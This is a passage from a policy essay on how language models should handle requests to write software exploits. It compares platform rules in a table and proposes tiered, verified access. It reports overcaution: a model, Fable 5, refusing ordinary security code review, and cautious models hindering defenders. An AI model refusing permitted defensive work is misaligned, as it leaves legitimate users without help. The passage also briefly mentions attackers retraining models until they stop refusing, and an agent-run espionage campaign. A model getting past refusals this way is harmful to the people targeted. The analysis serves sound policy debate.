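It is also worth keeping decisions about exploit requests independent of the affected vendor. Google develops both Gemini and the Chrome browser, while OpenAI and Anthropic sell coding agents that may have flaws. If one of these companies made its model more reluctant to write exploits for its own products, users would see only an ordinary refusal. There is no evidence that any of them does this.

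Favouritism is hard to establish from the results of the GitHub cases alone, but it is easier to check for in models. An outsider can write two requests about similar flaws, one in the model developer's product and one in a rival's, send each many times and compare the refusal rates. The same test isn't possible for GitHub's takedowns, because each one happens only once.

### Where the rules disagree

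Some of the nine rules put a line somewhere among the five requests. Others affect only how a developer draws or corrects it.

| Platform rule | Does it suit a language model? | Where it would put the line if used alone |
|---|---|---|
| Judge support for an attack | Yes, without waiting for harm | Between the lab demonstration and the adapted attack |
| Presume good purpose | For explanations and detection rules, and some demonstrations | Nowhere, since it would allow all five |
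| Weigh patch status | As a minor factor | Before the demonstration for a new flaw, nowhere for an old one |
| Be stricter where code runs | Yes, if the target counts too | Before any request that an agent carries out, even in a lab |
| Try a login wall first | Yes, as verified access | Depends on what the user can prove |
| Restrict narrowly and temporarily | In part | No line |
| Give notice and allow appeals | Yes | No line |
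| Recommend labels | No | No line |
| Stay independent of the vendor | Yes | The same place for every vendor |

No single rule gives an acceptable answer to all five requests. Presuming good intent would let the criminal group run its attack, while a strict rule on running code would stop the hospital's tester from practising in a lab. Under a rule based only on patch status, a model would refuse the tester in the first week and help the criminals a year later. The active-attack test comes closest, but it can't distinguish an authorized tester from an intruder who makes the same request.

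### A line stricter than GitHub's, or one as permissive

The best argument for a stricter line is that a model can refuse without taking anything away from the public. Tenable objected to the removal of Jang's exploit because defenders could no longer study it. Model developers can be stricter partly because GitHub's permissive rules keep the researcher's PoC online, where the bank's engineer can still download it after a model refuses.

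Language models also pose risks that hosted code doesn't. The espionage group that Anthropic reported in 2025 had an AI agent do most of its work, which no hosted file could have done. GPT-6 Cyber is far better at writing exploits than GPT-5.6 Sol. If models like these answered hacking requests without restriction, an attacker wouldn't need a published exploit.

One argument for letting language models follow rules as permissive as GitHub's is that refusals hinder defenders more than attackers. Attackers can choose an open-weight model that rarely refuses, or retrain one until it stops refusing. Defenders in large organisations often have to use the models their employers approve, which are usually more cautious. *Defensive Refusal Bias* argues that the defenders' disadvantage grows as both sides start to use agents.

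The privacy of a model's answers is also some reason to be permissive. A published exploit reaches every criminal who looks for it, whereas a private answer reaches only the person who asked. The developer can then watch what that person does and close the account, so it has a later chance to stop misuse that GitHub lacks. Another reason is that nobody has shown that refusals prevent attacks.

Strict filters can also stop very basic defensive work, such as reviewing code, which comes before the third of the five requests. Moussouris criticised the export control under which the US government had banned Fable 5 by June 2026. By her account, the model had refused to review open-source code for security issues in the tests that led to the ban. Willison (2026) agreed with her that coding models exist to fix bugs, and that security flaws are the most important bugs to fix.

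The two sides mainly disagree about how much a closed model adds to what attackers can already download. It probably adds little to a lab demonstration of an old flaw, since the open-weight agents in Saebo and colleagues' tests built most of the exploits when given a proof of concept. The best closed models may add a great deal to an attack on a well-defended organisation, although neither side has good measurements from real attacks.

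Language models should give everyone explanations and detection rules. They should give lab demonstrations to anyone who has verified their identity, including individuals, and to all users when the flaw is old and the target is clearly a practice system. Individual researchers need these demonstrations because government agencies ask for a minimised proof of concept (PoC) in vulnerability reports, but OpenAI's November rules put PoC development at an access level that individuals can't apply for. Adapted and live attacks should require a verified user and the target owner's confirmed permission, however old the flaw is.

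This rule is stricter than GitHub's about attacks on named organisations and more permissive than Fable 5's filters about demonstrations. A model following it would still refuse some honest people. A tester whose client is slow to confirm the scope would have to wait, and a student without identity documents who wanted to study a recently disclosed flaw would have to start from the researcher's file on GitHub.
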